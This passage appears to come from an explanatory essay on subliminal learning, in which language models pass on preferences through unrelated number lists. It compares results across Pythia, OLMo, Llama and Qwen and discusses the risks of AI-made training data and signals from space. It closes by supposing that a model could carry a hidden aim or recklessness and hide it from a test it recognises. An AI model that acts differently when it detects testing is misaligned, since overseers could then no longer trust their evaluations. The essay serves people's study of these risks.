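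Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated how numbers could carry a preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn with about the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in small models called Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent survived in another family, OLMo. An inspector with an untouched copy of the teacher might therefore notice that some numbers were unusually common, but could not tell from the numbers that this meant "cat".

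The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by adjusting all of a model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

### Why this matters more for AI-made data than for signals

If subliminal learning required identical starting weights, a distant sender couldn't use it, because the sender's machines wouldn't have started from the same weights as ours. Later experiments have loosened this requirement but not removed it.

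After training on the million lists from the Qwen model, a student built on Meta's Llama named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, which it had never done before. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different family did not improve at counting letters. It scored 9.8 per cent before training and 9.5 per cent after, although direct lessons raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than every untreated student, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, only 14 per cent of students did, and the typical gain was 2.5 points. There were exceptions, including a 61-point gain between two Pythia models with different starting weights.

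*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. That part seems to be what leaves a mark on unrelated data, so the mark has less effect on another model.

Preferences pass between different models much more easily under one kind of training. Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text while a teacher model supplied its probabilities for every next word or part of a word. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But this method requires the teacher to be present throughout training and the two models to share at least part of their vocabulary. A sender could provide the teacher only by transmitting it as a program, and running an alien program would carry more serious risks than the transfer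 of a preference for some animal.

Even models that researchers call different have all learned from human writing, divide text into similar pieces and represent common concepts such as cats. An alien machine might share none of these features. Subliminal learning is therefore very weak evidence that an AI trained on numbers from space would take on the sender's aims. The evidence would be stronger if the sender had copied one of our models, which a probe in the Solar System might be able to do.

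The worry is much more realistic for data made by AI on Earth. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and the effect is strongest if both models come from the same base model. Removing every mention of a trait from the text wouldn't reliably stop the new model from picking it up. But most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so we can't infer from them how readily a far more capable AI would pass on recklessness or a hidden aim.

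The experiments also reveal a problem separate from the theoretical limit on certifying programs, because a list of numbers is not a program. The same million lists affected one model strongly and another weakly, and a person could read them all without developing a preference for cats. Whether data are safe can depend on what learns from them, so nobody can settle the question by examining the data alone.

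Developers could take the sensible precaution of training a disposable copy of their model on the data to see what changed. But Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pick up a preference varied greatly with how far its original training had gone, so a good result for one version wouldn't show that the data was safe for another. The testers would also have to know which trait to look for, and if the trait were recklessness, a copy that recognised the test might not show it.
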